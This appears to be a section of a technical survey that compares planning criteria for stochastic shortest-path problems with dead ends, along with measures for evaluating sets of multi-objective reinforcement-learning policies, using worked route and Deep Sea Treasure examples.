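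The cost of a failed run is real, but counting it can favour an early accident over a late one, as it did with undiscounted step penalties. Compare two new routes, each with a 10% risk:

| Route | Accident | Arrival | Mean cost of successful runs | Mean cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early risk | Step 1 | Step 12 | 12 | 10.9 |
| Late risk | Step 11 | Step 11 | 11 | 11 |

The late-risk route dominates the early-risk route at every point in time, since its successful runs reach the goal sooner and its accidents happen later. S3P selects the late-risk route, but MCMP selects the early-risk route because its failed runs take less time.

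All these criteria put success probability before everything else. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, prove that this can justify any cost. Their proof uses a single choice between two actions. The first is certain to reach the goal but costs more than L + 1. The second costs 1 and reaches the goal with a probability between 1 − δ and 1. A planner that puts success probability first always takes the first action, however large L is and however small δ is.

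Few people always choose the option most likely to succeed, however small its advantage. Crispino, Freire and Delgado, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, imagine someone at home at 11 a.m. who has to be at the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving at once gives a 0.999 chance of arriving on time, and leaving two hours later gives 0.998. Under any criterion that puts success first, the traveller should leave at once, even if the difference were a thousand times smaller.

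### A price on failure

A planner can accept a little more risk for a large saving if the user sets a finite penalty for failure. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, someone remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get them there in time, while an airline flight is much cheaper but has a connection they might miss. Missing the concert costs them only the price of the concert ticket, so they should take the airline flight.

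The obvious way to model this is to charge a penalty D for entering a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues found that this can make a hopeful state look worse than a hopeless one. Suppose D is 100 and the only action available in some state costs 1.01, reaches the goal with probability 0.01 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is

1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01,

slightly more than the cost of being in the dead end already. A larger penalty doesn't help. If the chance of success is ε and the action costs ε(D + 1), the expected cost is D + ε for every D.

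Their solution, fSSPUDE, allows the agent to give up in any state by paying D:

J(s) = min{D, minₐ [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′)]}.

No state can now have a higher cost than a dead end. Giving up works like a high-cost action that always reaches the goal, so the problem is an ordinary SSP again and the usual algorithms apply.

For the four routes, the expected costs are as follows, if an agent that sets off gives up only in the hazard:

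| Policy | Expected cost | D = 2 | D = 10 | D = 21 | D = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up at once | D | 2 | 10 | 21 | 40 |
| Shortcut | 1.8 + 0.2D | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6 | 9.8 |
| Middle route | 4.6 + 0.1D | 4.8 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Slow route | 5.5 + 0.1D | 5.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 9.5 |

If D is below 2.25, the journey isn't worth making. Between 2.25 and 21 the agent takes the shortcut, and above 21 it takes the detour. The middle route is never the best choice, because it beats the shortcut only when D is above 28 and the detour only when D is below 14.

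The user chooses D but cannot directly control the probability of success. In a second example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and another costs 3 and always succeeds. At D = 4 both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner may return either. The planner can even return a policy that is both riskier and slower than another, as in the earlier example with expected costs of 19 and 20.

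In a given problem, a large enough D ensures that the optimal policy has the highest possible success probability. Kolobov and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that above some threshold for D the optimal policies are exactly those of iSSPUDE. This can't hold in general, because the early-risk route costs 10.9 + 0.1D and the late-risk route 11 + 0.1D. The early-risk route therefore has the lower cost at every penalty large enough to make the journey worthwhile, yet iSSPUDE selects the late-risk route. Their proof sketch compares only policies with different success probabilities. Among equally safe policies, a large penalty gives the same choice as MCMP, which also counts the costs of failed runs. Freire and Delgado prove a more limited version, in which cost separates equally safe policies only if both are certain to succeed.

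The difference didn't show up when Kolobov and colleagues tested 21 benchmark problems. With D = 500, the planner found a policy that was optimal under both criteria, at least ten times as fast as the iSSPUDE algorithm. Raising D to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of at most 1.5. A large penalty is therefore an attractive shortcut in practice, although users have no general rule for choosing its size. *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Pereira and de Barros, 2026) later added a finite penalty to Q-learning, for agents that have to learn by trial and error.

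### A bonus for reaching the goal

Freire and Delgado object that no single penalty suits every problem. Their criterion, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), instead limits how much cost can ever matter. A run with total cost C is worth

u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and u(C) if it does not.

The utility u falls as the cost rises but stays between two limits, U_min and U_max. If K, the bonus for reaching the goal, is greater than U_max − U_min, every successful run is worth more than every failed one, whatever their costs. The planner maximises the average worth over all runs, so it can still choose a policy with a slightly lower chance of success if that policy's cost is much lower.

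How much lower that chance can be depends only on K and the range of u. To see why, scale u to run from 0 to 1 and suppose that an agent in a dead end pays forever, so that a failed run is worth 0. A policy with success probability P is worth at least KP, even if its successful runs are ruinously expensive. A policy with a lower success probability P′ is worth at most P′(1 + K), even if its successful runs cost nothing. It can therefore win only if

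P′/P > K/(1 + K).

For a general utility range, the 1 becomes U_max − U_min. Freire and Delgado compare a policy that succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The ratio of the second success probability to the first is 89/90, so the first policy is always preferred when K is above 89. With a smaller K, the second may be preferred, depending on u.

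For the traveller to the airport, the ratio is 998/999, so the bound forces an immediate departure only if K exceeds 998. A user can set K without knowing anything about airports, by deciding what proportional loss in the chance of success is never acceptable. Crispino and colleagues call this guarantee "α-strong probability-to-goal priority", where α is the lowest acceptable ratio. They identify only one other criterion that can provide it for every α, a variant of MCMP that fixes the success probability at a chosen fraction of the maximum. Finite penalties and discounting provide it only for α = 0, which allows any loss in the chance of success.

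GUBS can also select the middle route. Suppose u is almost 1 for any cost up to 5 and almost 0 from 6 on, as it might be for a passenger with a train to catch. The four routes are then worth approximately:

| Route | Value | K = 2 | K = 8 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.8(1 + K) | 2.4 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Middle route | 0.9(1 + K) | 2.7 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Detour | K | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Slow route | 0.9K | 1.8 | 7.2 | 9 |

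The middle route is better for any K below 9, but K must exceed 1 for every success to rank above every failure. The upper limit of 9 comes from the earlier bound, since 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9, the ratio of the two routes' success probabilities.

The form of u matters as much as K. A common choice is an exponential, u(C) = γᶜ with γ below 1. The inequality that ruled out the middle route under a discounted reward also rules it out under any exponential utility, whatever the value of K. With γ = 0.9, the agent takes the shortcut only if K is below about 0.58, so an agent that values every success above every failure takes the detour.

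Freire and Delgado tested an exponential utility on a river 5 squares wide and 100 long. The agent starts on one bank near a waterfall and has to reach the opposite bank. It can swim across from any point, but the current may sweep it downstream at each move, and the waterfall is a dead end. Crossing by a bridge at the far end always succeeds, at a cost of 201. They tested probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 of drifting downstream.

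With K = 1, the bound guarantees a success probability of only one half, but the policies in the experiment achieved more than 0.96 in every current. As K increased to 30, the agent switched to the bridge only in the strongest current. In the other two, it continued to swim, with a success probability very close to 1. Under MAXPROB and S3P, it would always take the bridge.

In the two weaker currents, finite penalties and discounting gave much the same trade-off between success and cost as GUBS. In the strongest current, GUBS did worse, with a lower success probability for a given mean cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to a risk-averse utility, but the exponential they used is convex, so an agent using it prefers uncertain costs and will accept a higher mean cost to get them. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (Freire, Delgado and Reis, 2019) later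 correctly describes such utilities as risk-prone. Consistent with this, the results improved when Freire and Delgado made the utility less curved.

The best action under GUBS can depend on how much cost the agent has already accumulated. With γ = 0.7 and K = 1.1, an agent starting the four routes with no accumulated cost values the shortcut at 1.27 and the detour at 1.22. If it has already accumulated the cost of one step, the values are 1.15 and 1.18, so it takes the detour. Each unit of accumulated cost shrinks the part of the utility that depends on cost, while the bonus stays the same size. Freire and colleagues prove that, above some level of accumulated cost, an agent with an exponential utility should put success first. They solve the problem exactly by working backwards from that level, though storing an action for every combination of state and accumulated cost can take a lot of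 memory.

The bound also helps a user who wants a success probability of at least p. If the highest achievable probability is P\*, a bonus of p/(P\* − p) guarantees a probability above p. Roche, Chanel and Watanabe (2026), in *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, derive another formula for a goal reward that guarantees a requested threshold. On two benchmarks, one of them aircraft routing, their method cut expected cost significantly compared with planning that puts success first. These formulas give a sufficient reward that may be larger than necessary, so the resulting policy may be safer than the user requested.

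### A limit on the risk

A planner can also take the required level of safety as an input and enforce it directly. A constrained SSP minimises one expected cost while keeping others below fixed limits:

minimise E[C₀] subject to E[Cⱼ] ≤ cⱼ for every j.

If one cost is 1 for entering the hazard and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of an accident. As in the reach-avoid problem, a linear programme can find the best policy, which often has to randomise. *I-dual* (Trevizan, Thiebaux and colleagues, 2017) avoids examining every state by searching outwards from the start and solving a series of smaller linear programmes.

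A chance-constrained SSP limits the probability of entering an undesirable state within a fixed number of steps, and stops counting costs once the agent enters one. With a 10% limit on accidents, the shortcut is too risky. The middle route costs 4.6, the slow route 5.5 and the detour 6, so the agent takes the middle route if it must pick one of the four. If the planner allows lotteries, a coin toss between the shortcut and the detour costs only 3.9 and uses the full 10%, much as the reach-avoid lottery did.

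Roche and colleagues point out that the limit reduces the failure-seeking bias but doesn't remove it. Both the early-risk and the late-risk route comply with a 10% limit, and the planner takes the early-risk route.

If the agent can't avoid dead ends, the user may also have to choose a penalty to keep the expected cost finite, and a large penalty can make the limit irrelevant. With a penalty above 21 on the four routes, the agent takes the detour even if the operator would accept a 20% risk. Roche and colleagues found this effect in a driving problem with 1,302 states. At a penalty of 100, the planner returned a policy certain to succeed, whatever success probability they asked for. At a penalty of 50, it returned one with a success probability of about 0.94 when they asked for only 0.15.

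### Counting only the runs that succeed

Roche and colleagues propose to drop failed runs from the cost and control them through the constraint alone. Their criterion is to

minimise E[C | success] subject to P ≥ p,

where the user chooses the minimum success probability p. They give the example of drones on their way to a wildfire. If a drone crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds contribute nothing to putting out the fire. The operator cares how many drones arrive and how quickly. If p is the highest achievable success probability, the criterion is the same as S3P.

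At p = 0.9, the middle route has a conditional cost of 5. The coin toss between the shortcut and the detour also succeeds with probability 0.9, and its conditional cost is

(0.5 × 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 6)/0.9 = 4.22.

The criterion therefore selects the coin toss, although the coin toss does not dominate the middle route, which is far more likely to succeed by step 5. If the operator rules out lotteries, the criterion selects the middle route.

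The conditional cost is a ratio, and this makes the agent's past relevant. Roche and colleagues write it as

E[C | success] = V/P,

where V is the expected cost when failed runs count as zero. Suppose an agent has already spent c. Its contribution to V is c times its chance of succeeding from now on, plus the expected future cost of the runs that succeed. The more it has spent, the more a success adds to V. Two agents in the same state with different past costs may therefore need different actions. No other fact about the past matters.

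A small example from their paper shows why a stationary policy can fall short. In its only decision state, the agent can make a safe attempt, which costs 5, succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it where it is. It can also make a risky attempt, which costs 1, succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in a dead end. For a minimum success probability of 0.64, we can work out the best policy of each kind:

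| Policy | Success probability | Conditional cost |
|---|---|---|
| One safe attempt, then a risky one | 0.64 | 5.84 |
| Choose at random before every attempt | 0.64 | 6.13 |
| Draw once between "always safe" and "always risky" | 0.64 | 8.66 |

The best policy needs to know whether the agent has already made its safe attempt, and the amount spent supplies this information.

To compute an optimal policy, Roche and colleagues assume that costs are whole numbers and that the agent has a fixed budget, such as a battery charge. A run that exceeds the budget counts as a failure. They add the amount spent to the state, which rules out cycles because the amount always rises. The algorithm then has three nested parts:

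1. **Guess the best conditional cost, λ.** Among policies that meet the threshold, find the one with the lowest V − λP. If the result is zero, λ is correct. If not, replace λ with the V/P of the policy found and repeat.
2. **Replace the threshold with a price.** Minimise V − (λ + μ)P instead, and adjust μ until the success probability matches the threshold.
3. **Work backwards from the end of the budget.** A run that reaches the goal at cost C receives a charge of C − (λ + μ), and a failed run receives a charge of zero.

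The search for μ generally ends with two deterministic policies, one slightly too risky and one safer than necessary. The agent picks one of them at random at the start. On the four routes, the shortcut has V = 1.6 and P = 0.8, and the detour has V = 6 and P = 1. They tie when λ + μ = 22, and equal weights give a success probability of exactly 0.9. In general, the weight on the riskier policy is the safer policy's success probability minus p, divided by the difference between the two success probabilities. The paper's pseudocode mistakenly assigns this weight to the safer policy, which would miss the threshold unless the weights were equal.

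Because of the charge in the last part, once a run has cost more than λ + μ, reaching the goal is worse for the objective than failing. Suppose an agent takes a road that is clear with probability 0.8 and congested otherwise. It arrives at step 2 if the road is clear and at step 10 if it is congested. If the agent always keeps going, it is certain to succeed, with a mean cost of 3.6. If the operator requires a success probability of only 0.8, the agent can lower the conditional cost to 2 by abandoning every run in which it meets congestion. The policy that keeps going dominates the one that gives up, whether the agent crashes or waits forever in the abandoned runs.

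A chance-constrained planner can favour early failures because they incur little cost, and a planner that minimises conditional cost can favour failure over a late success. Cost already incurred makes the agent more reckless here, whereas it made the agent more careful under GUBS. With λ + μ at 22, an agent that reaches the four routes after incurring any cost should take the shortcut. The incentive to let slow runs fail disappears only if the operator asks for the highest achievable success probability.

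Roche and colleagues tested the method on 16 problems with at least 1,000 states each. Seven were versions of the river, and nine were versions of Triangle Tireworld, in which a car crosses a triangular grid and may get a flat tyre after each move. Spare tyres are available along the longer border route, but there are few or none in the interior. For each problem, they set 20 thresholds and measured how much the method reduced conditional cost compared with S3P. They also compared it with the best result from a constrained planner run with four penalties.

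On Tireworld, the new method reduced conditional cost by an average of 10% to 23%, depending on the problem, while the constrained planner reduced it by 0% to 7%. On the river, the average reductions were 23% to 50% for the new method and 0% to 40% for the constrained planner. The largest single reduction was 61%. The new method solved every problem in under 5 seconds, while the constrained planner took up to 51 seconds.

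The comparison favours the new method, since neither rival tries to minimise conditional cost. Roche and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that no earlier planner did. A more practical problem is that the averages cover required success probabilities from very low to very high, so they do not show how much the method lowers conditional cost for an operator who needs 95% success. Lowering the required probability can never raise the optimal conditional cost, so the reductions are largest where the operator tolerates the most failures. In the driving problem with 1,302 states, the conditional cost was 28.4 when the required probability was 0.02, compared with about 47 for a policy that always succeeds. But the planner's policy succeeded only 2% of the time, which few operators would consider efficient.

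### The criteria side by side

The table assumes that each step has a cost of 1 and, for GUBS, that every failed run has the lowest utility. "Only in a tie" means that a dominated policy can tie for first place with a policy that dominates it but can never beat it. For S3P and GUBS, such ties arise only between policies with the same chance of success by every date, because neither criterion depends on when accidents happen or on whether a failed run ends in an accident or wanders forever.

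| Criterion | What the user supplies | Choice among the four routes | Can it select a time-dominated policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAXPROB | Nothing | Detour | Only in a tie |
| iSSPUDE and S3P | Costs | Detour | Only in a tie |
| Min-Cost given Max-Prob | Costs | Detour | Yes, if its failures come early |
| fSSPUDE | Costs and a penalty D | Shortcut for D between 2.25 and 21, detour above 21 | Yes, if its failures come early |
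| GUBS | A utility for costs and a bonus K | Shortcut, middle route or detour, depending on both | Only in a tie |
| Chance-constrained SSP | Costs, a time horizon and a limit on risk | At 10%, a coin toss between shortcut and detour, or the middle route without lotteries | Yes, if its failures come early |
| Conditional cost with a minimum success probability | Costs, the minimum and a budget | At 0.9, a coin toss between shortcut and detour, or the middle route without lotteries | Yes, if it abandons slow runs |

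## How are sets of learned policies compared, and what do the comparisons miss?

Each of the planning criteria selects one policy, so the user has to state a penalty, a utility or a risk limit in advance. A learning algorithm can instead produce many undominated policies and let the user choose at the end. To evaluate such algorithms, researchers compare the sets of policies they produce, and most of the measures they use consider only each policy's average returns.

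### Learning many policies in one run

Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each action in each state. Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, introduced, stores a set of value vectors instead, one for each undominated way of continuing after the action. It keeps two records for action a in state s: the average immediate reward vector, R(s, a), and the undominated vectors available from the next state, ND(s, a). The set for the action is then

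Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γND(s, a),

which means adding R(s, a) to every discounted vector in ND(s, a).

In an example from the paper, γ is 1, and the only action at the start gives a reward of (0.2, 0) and leads to a state with three actions. These are worth (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6), and each ends the run. None dominates another, so one update gives the starting action the set (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6). If a fourth final action were worth (0.8, 0.4), the algorithm would discard it before the update, because (0.9, 0.5) dominates it.

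The user then picks a vector, such as (2.2, 0.4). The agent takes the starting action, subtracts the reward of (0.2, 0), and looks for an action with the remaining value, (2.0, 0.4). It has to track the remaining value because a series of undominated actions can form a dominated policy. For example, the machine that makes two products follows a dominated policy if it always makes one of each instead of alternating.

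When outcomes are random, the algorithm keeps a separate record for each possible next state and weights the vectors by how often each state has occurred. For the four routes at γ = 0.8, it would keep the shortcut, the middle route and the detour. It learns only deterministic policies, so it would not compare the middle route with a coin toss between the shortcut and the detour.

### Solving one weighted problem after another

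The other common approach is to choose some weights, learn the best policy for that weighted sum, and repeat with new weights. Its weakness is easy to see in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine searches a grid for one of ten treasures. The agent wants a valuable treasure but loses 1 on the time objective for every step:

| Steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
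| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |

The policies for reaching the ten treasures are all Pareto-optimal. Pareto Q-learning found all ten, but when Van Moffaert and Nowé tried ten evenly spaced weights, they found only the policies for the nearest and furthest treasures. On a plot of treasure against steps, the line between those two rises by about 6.8 units of treasure per step, and the other eight lie below it. At 14 steps, for example, the line is at about 90, but the treasure is worth only 50. The agent therefore takes the furthest treasure if the penalty for each step is less than about 6.8 units of treasure, and the nearest if it is more.

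Even where weighted sums can reach the whole front, evenly spaced weights may produce clusters of similar policies with large gaps between them. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, adjust the weights during training to prevent this. Their method has four steps:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and partly train a policy for each.
2. Measure the distance between neighbouring policies' values.
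3. Choose new weights that should make these distances equal.
4. Continue training from the existing policies, and repeat.

The test of SURF used a version of Deep Sea Treasure with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty keeps the policies random and the Pareto front smooth, so weighted sums can reach all of it. The largest gap between neighboring points on the front was 17 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights, and 1.5 times with SURF. SURF doesn't help with the original task, where no weights select the eight intermediate treasures.

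### One number for a whole set

Hypervolume is probably the most widely reported measure of a set of policies. With two objectives, each policy's value vector forms a rectangle with a reference point that is worse than all the vectors, with the two points at opposite corners. The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. Adding an undominated policy increases the hypervolume if the policy is better than the reference point on every objective.

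Van Moffaert and Nowé use a reference point of 25 steps and no treasure. The policy that reaches the nearest treasure covers a rectangle of area 24 × 1 = 24, and the policy that reaches the furthest covers one of 6 × 124 = 744. The rectangles overlap by 6 × 1 = 6, so the two policies together have a hypervolume of 762. The paper reports 768, which counts the overlap twice. All ten policies together have a hypervolume of 1,155, so these two, the only ones that weighted sums find, account for about two-thirds of it.

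The choice of reference point can reverse a ranking. Suppose one algorithm finds the treasures worth 1 and 124, and another finds those worth 16 and 50:

| Treasures found | Hypervolume, reference at 25 steps | Hypervolume, reference at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 124 | 762 | 142 |
| 16 and 50 | 630 | 380 |

Moving the reference point from 25 steps to 20 shrinks the furthest treasure's rectangle from 6 steps wide to 1. Both reference points follow published advice. Van Moffaert and Nowé recommend a pessimistic point based on the worst value any policy could get, while *PRISM* (2026) describes the usual choice as the worst values on the front or slightly worse, which here means about 20 steps. One precaution is to report hypervolume at several reference points. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this, and its method had the highest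 hypervolume at all of them.

Expected utility, another common measure, needs no reference point. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the average weighted return when weights are drawn from a probability distribution and the agent follows the policy intended for those weights. It is easier to interpret than hypervolume because it estimates how satisfied a randomly chosen user would be. But this assumes that every user values outcomes by a weighted sum of the objectives. In Deep Sea Treasure, the policies for the nearest and furthest treasures are enough to achieve the highest possible expected utility, so losing the policies for the other eight does not lower it.

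For the four routes at γ = 0.8, we can compare what each measure gains from the middle route and from the coin toss between the shortcut and the detour. The table uses a reference point of 0 for the goal and −1 for the hazard, and gives every division of the weight between the two objectives the same probability:

| Set of policies | Hypervolume | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut and detour | 0.578 | 0.259 |
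| Shortcut, detour and middle route | 0.582 | 0.259 |
| Shortcut, detour and coin toss | 0.593 | 0.259 |

Adding the middle route or the coin toss does not change expected utility, since no weights make either one better than both original routes. Hypervolume increases more with the coin toss, which has a higher discounted chance of reaching the goal. Neither measure reflects the middle route's 0.9 chance of success by step 5, compared with only 0.4 for the coin toss.

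Hypervolume would reflect this if each date on the goal and hazard curves were a separate objective, because the middle route would then cover a region that no lottery over the other routes covers. However, *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that calculating hypervolume exactly quickly becomes computationally demanding as the number of objectives grows, and that hypervolume favours policies in the centre of the front.

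Hypervolume is also a poor measure of how well a set covers the front. Jiang and colleagues tested five methods on a task that trades fishing against collecting wood. The hypervolumes were almost identical, between 0.239 and 0.240, but the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. Even spacing is not a sufficient test either. In Deep Sea Treasure, a method that blends trained models produced the most evenly spaced policies, but none of them were on the front.

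### Good policies discarded during learning

An algorithm that learns many policies at once has to compare them before it has finished learning their values. It may therefore discard a policy that only appears to be dominated. d’Almeida and Mossé (2026), in *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons*, identify three causes of these false dominations in tasks that have no fixed end:

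- **Unequal lengths.** Suppose one trajectory has earned 3 per step for two steps and another 1 per step for ten. The totals are 6 and 10, so the longer one seems better, although it earns less per step.
- **Estimates that have not converged.** The agent's estimates settle quickly for actions it tries often. An action it has rarely tried may look worse only because its estimate doesn't yet include later rewards.
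- **Undetected cycles.** A loop that earns 2 every step forever may appear in the records as a three-step path worth 6, and lose to a path that earns 10 and stops.

To compare trajectories of unequal length, d'Almeida and Mossé add length as another objective. When rewards are positive, a longer trajectory counts as worse on this objective, so the two trajectories become (6, −2) and (10, −10) and neither dominates. When rewards are negative, a longer trajectory counts as better, because otherwise the shortest trajectory would always have the smallest total penalty. The user can ignore the extra objective when choosing a policy. To speed up convergence, they estimate immediate rewards separately from later ones, much as Pareto Q-learning does. To detect cycles, they label each segment of a trajectory and check whether a new step leads back into the same trajectory.

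Experiments tested these remedies by removing one at a time on a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which the submarine returns to the start after each treasure and continues. Results were averaged over 20 runs. Without separate reward estimates, the hypervolume was significantly lower. Without cycle detection, it was close to zero for stationary policies. Removing the length objective made no difference, because the task's time penalty already serves the same purpose. These results support the remedies for slow convergence and cycles but provide no evidence about the one for unequal lengths.

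Length is also a doubtful objective when accidents end a run. The slow route is shorter on average than the detour (5.5 steps against 6) only because a tenth of the agents on the slow route crash at step 1. With length as an objective, the detour no longer dominates the slow route. If the user drops length after training and doesn't discount, the detour dominates all three other routes, because speed no longer counts. Even if the user keeps length, the coin toss dominates the middle route, because it has the same chances of success and failure but lasts 3.9 steps on average instead of 4.6.

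d’Almeida and Mossé add length instead of discounting because discounting can change which trade-offs appear on the front, as it did for the four routes. The same happens in the original Deep Sea Treasure. At γ = 0.9, a delay of four steps reduces the value of a treasure by about a third, so the treasure worth 24 at 13 steps is worth less than the one worth 16 at 9 steps. The nearer treasure also has the smaller time penalty, so it dominates, and the front shrinks from ten policies to nine. At γ = 0.75, the treasure worth 124 disappears from the front as well.

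This is a distortion only for users who do not discount. D’Almeida and Mossé instead divide a trajectory's return by its length, which also changes the front. They find that when the submarine can collect treasures indefinitely, only one treasure gives the best average reward. In their version of the task, that treasure is worth 8.2 and is three steps away. Someone who wants a single large treasure needs a different policy.

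### Comparing whole distributions

Some researchers compare the full distribution of returns instead of the averages. In *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues say that one policy dominates another if their distributions differ and the first has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that never falls when a return rises. Röpke and colleagues, whose example of two treatment plans showed how averages can mislead, use a slightly different test. For every pair of return levels, one per objective, the dominating policy must be no more likely than the other to end at or below both. It must also have a strictly better distribution on at least one objective taken alone.

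Either test separates the middle route from the coin toss. Let the returns be the discounted goal reward and the discounted hazard penalty. A run then ends with

- (γᵗ⁻¹, 0) if it reaches the goal at step t,
- (0, 0) if it never ends, or
- (0, −γᵗ⁻¹) if it hits the hazard at step t.

Any two of these vectors can be ranked, in the same order that time-indexed dominance uses. Both tests therefore give the same results as comparing G(t) and H(t) at every date, for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. The distribution of discounted returns preserves the timing that the discounted average loses, because each arrival date gives a different return.

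The returns have to record time in some way. With γ = 1 and no time objective, the middle route and the coin toss both give (1, 0) with probability 0.9 and (0, −1) with probability 0.1, so even comparing whole distributions cannot distinguish them.

Röpke and colleagues prove that a policy that dominates another under their test also dominates it on average returns. The test therefore never removes a policy from the Pareto front, though it may also keep policies outside the front. They also prove that, with two objectives, a dominating policy has a higher expected utility for everyone who is "multivariate risk-averse", meaning they prefer to avoid a lottery that includes the worst outcome on both objectives.

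However, the patient in their own example is not such a person, because the patient multiplies effectiveness by comfort, so improving one matters more when the other is high. Suppose plan C gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and plan D gives (0, 0) or (0.9, 1) with equal probability. C dominates D under the test of Röpke and colleagues, but the patient's expected utility is 0 under C and 0.45 under D. The test of Cai and colleagues ranks neither plan above the other, since it has to hold for every such utility function, including the patient's.

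Keeping more policies leaves the user with more to choose from. Röpke and colleagues tested their method on small random problems, the largest with 15 states, four actions and at most seven steps. An average of 639 policies were undominated, and only 3.4% of them were on the Pareto front. About half of the undominated policies remained after removing every policy dominated by a lottery over the others. Learning took 17 hours on average, even though the program limited the number of distributions it stored.

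Cai and colleagues avoid storing such large sets by generating varied utility functions and training one policy for each. The agent tracks the returns it has collected so far, and its reward at each step is the change in their utility. They prove that a policy with the highest expected utility is undominated if the utility function is strictly increasing. The method learns only policies that maximize expected utility under one of the generated functions. At γ = 0.8, it would learn the middle route only if one of those functions rose steeply between 0.33 and 0.41, the discounted rewards for reaching the goal at steps 6 and 5. Chouaki and colleagues instead train the policies for all the utility functions at the same time, using shared experience.

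In tests on five tasks, Cai and colleagues trained 20 policies with each method and generated 100 random constraints on the returns. For each constraint, they recorded the highest probability with which any policy in the set satisfied it. Their method had the highest average on four tasks and tied for the highest on the fifth. On Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, it averaged 0.76, compared with 0.47 for the next-best method.

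The results for Deep Sea Treasure show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Method | Expected utility | Hypervolume | Average probability of meeting a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues' method | 6.70 | 8.68 | 0.90 |
| GPI-PD | 5.93 | 9.75 | 0.85 |
| GPI-LS | 5.04 | 9.36 | 0.85 |
| Optimistic Linear Support | 4.64 | 10.28 | 0.80 |

The three competing methods all choose new weights as they learn. The method of Cai and colleagues is best on expected utility and worst on hypervolume, while Optimistic Linear Support is the reverse. Reporting only one of these measures could therefore make either method look best, depending on the measure.

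### Similar scores, different behaviour

Mone and colleagues tested whether neighbouring points on a Pareto front represent similar policies, as users may assume. They recorded 50 runs of each policy and trained a neural network to map each run's states and actions to a point in a three-dimensional space, with similar runs close together. They then averaged each policy's points and checked whether its nearest neighbours on the front were also its nearest neighbours in this space.

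They measured agreement with two scores, trustworthiness and continuity, which are close to 1 when the neighbours match. One score falls when policies that behave alike are far apart on the front, and the other when neighbours on the front behave differently:

| Task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure with treasures along a smooth curve | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Deep Sea Treasure with treasures to the left and right | 0.51 | 0.47 |
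| HalfCheetah, 80 policies | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopper, 160 policies | 0.945 | 0.951 |

In the left-right version, two policies can collect almost the same treasure in almost the same time while the submarine travels in opposite directions. Mone and colleagues imagine that one side is hostile territory that the designer forgot to include in the objectives. They designed this task to produce a mismatch, so it shows only that the problem is possible. The two robot tasks, where neighbouring policies mostly behaved alike, are better evidence of how common the problem is.

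Overall scores can be high even when there are exceptions. Mone and colleagues also compared each pair of neighbouring policies on the front and watched videos of the pairs whose behaviour differed most. In one Hopper pair, one policy threw the robot's torso forward with large movements and the other kept it upright with small, smooth ones. The differences in HalfCheetah were hard to see. The method can find such pairs, but somebody who knows the application has to decide whether the differences matter.

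Averaging the runs could also hide a lottery. In a simple hand-made version of the behaviour space, Mone and colleagues describe a run by its net movement to the right and its movement down. A policy that goes left half the time and right half the time has the same average as one that goes straight down. The coin toss could resemble the middle route in the same way if the middle route's point lay halfway between the other two. Comparing individual runs would reveal the difference, because no run of the coin toss follows the middle route.

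### Benchmarks that report reward and cost separately

Safe reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a limit on cost, not as an objective to trade against reward. *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains that in the Goal tasks of Safety Gymnasium, a widely used benchmark, the reward measures progress towards a goal and the cost measures violations such as contact with hazards. Each agent therefore has two scores, and researchers need a rule to rank two agents when neither is better on both.

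Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compare seven safe learning methods and one that ignores safety on eight simulated robot tasks. They call a policy safe if its average cost per run is below 25, and the safe policy with the highest reward wins the task. No method was best on every task. Other papers use different rules:

- *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also checks the cost limit first and then compares the rewards of the methods that meet it.
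- *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) selects the method with the lowest cost if all of them cost more than an agent trained without constraints. Otherwise, it selects the best trade-off between lower cost and preserved reward.
- *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) discards dominated methods, rescales reward and cost, and selects the method that has the highest weighted sum over the largest range of weights.

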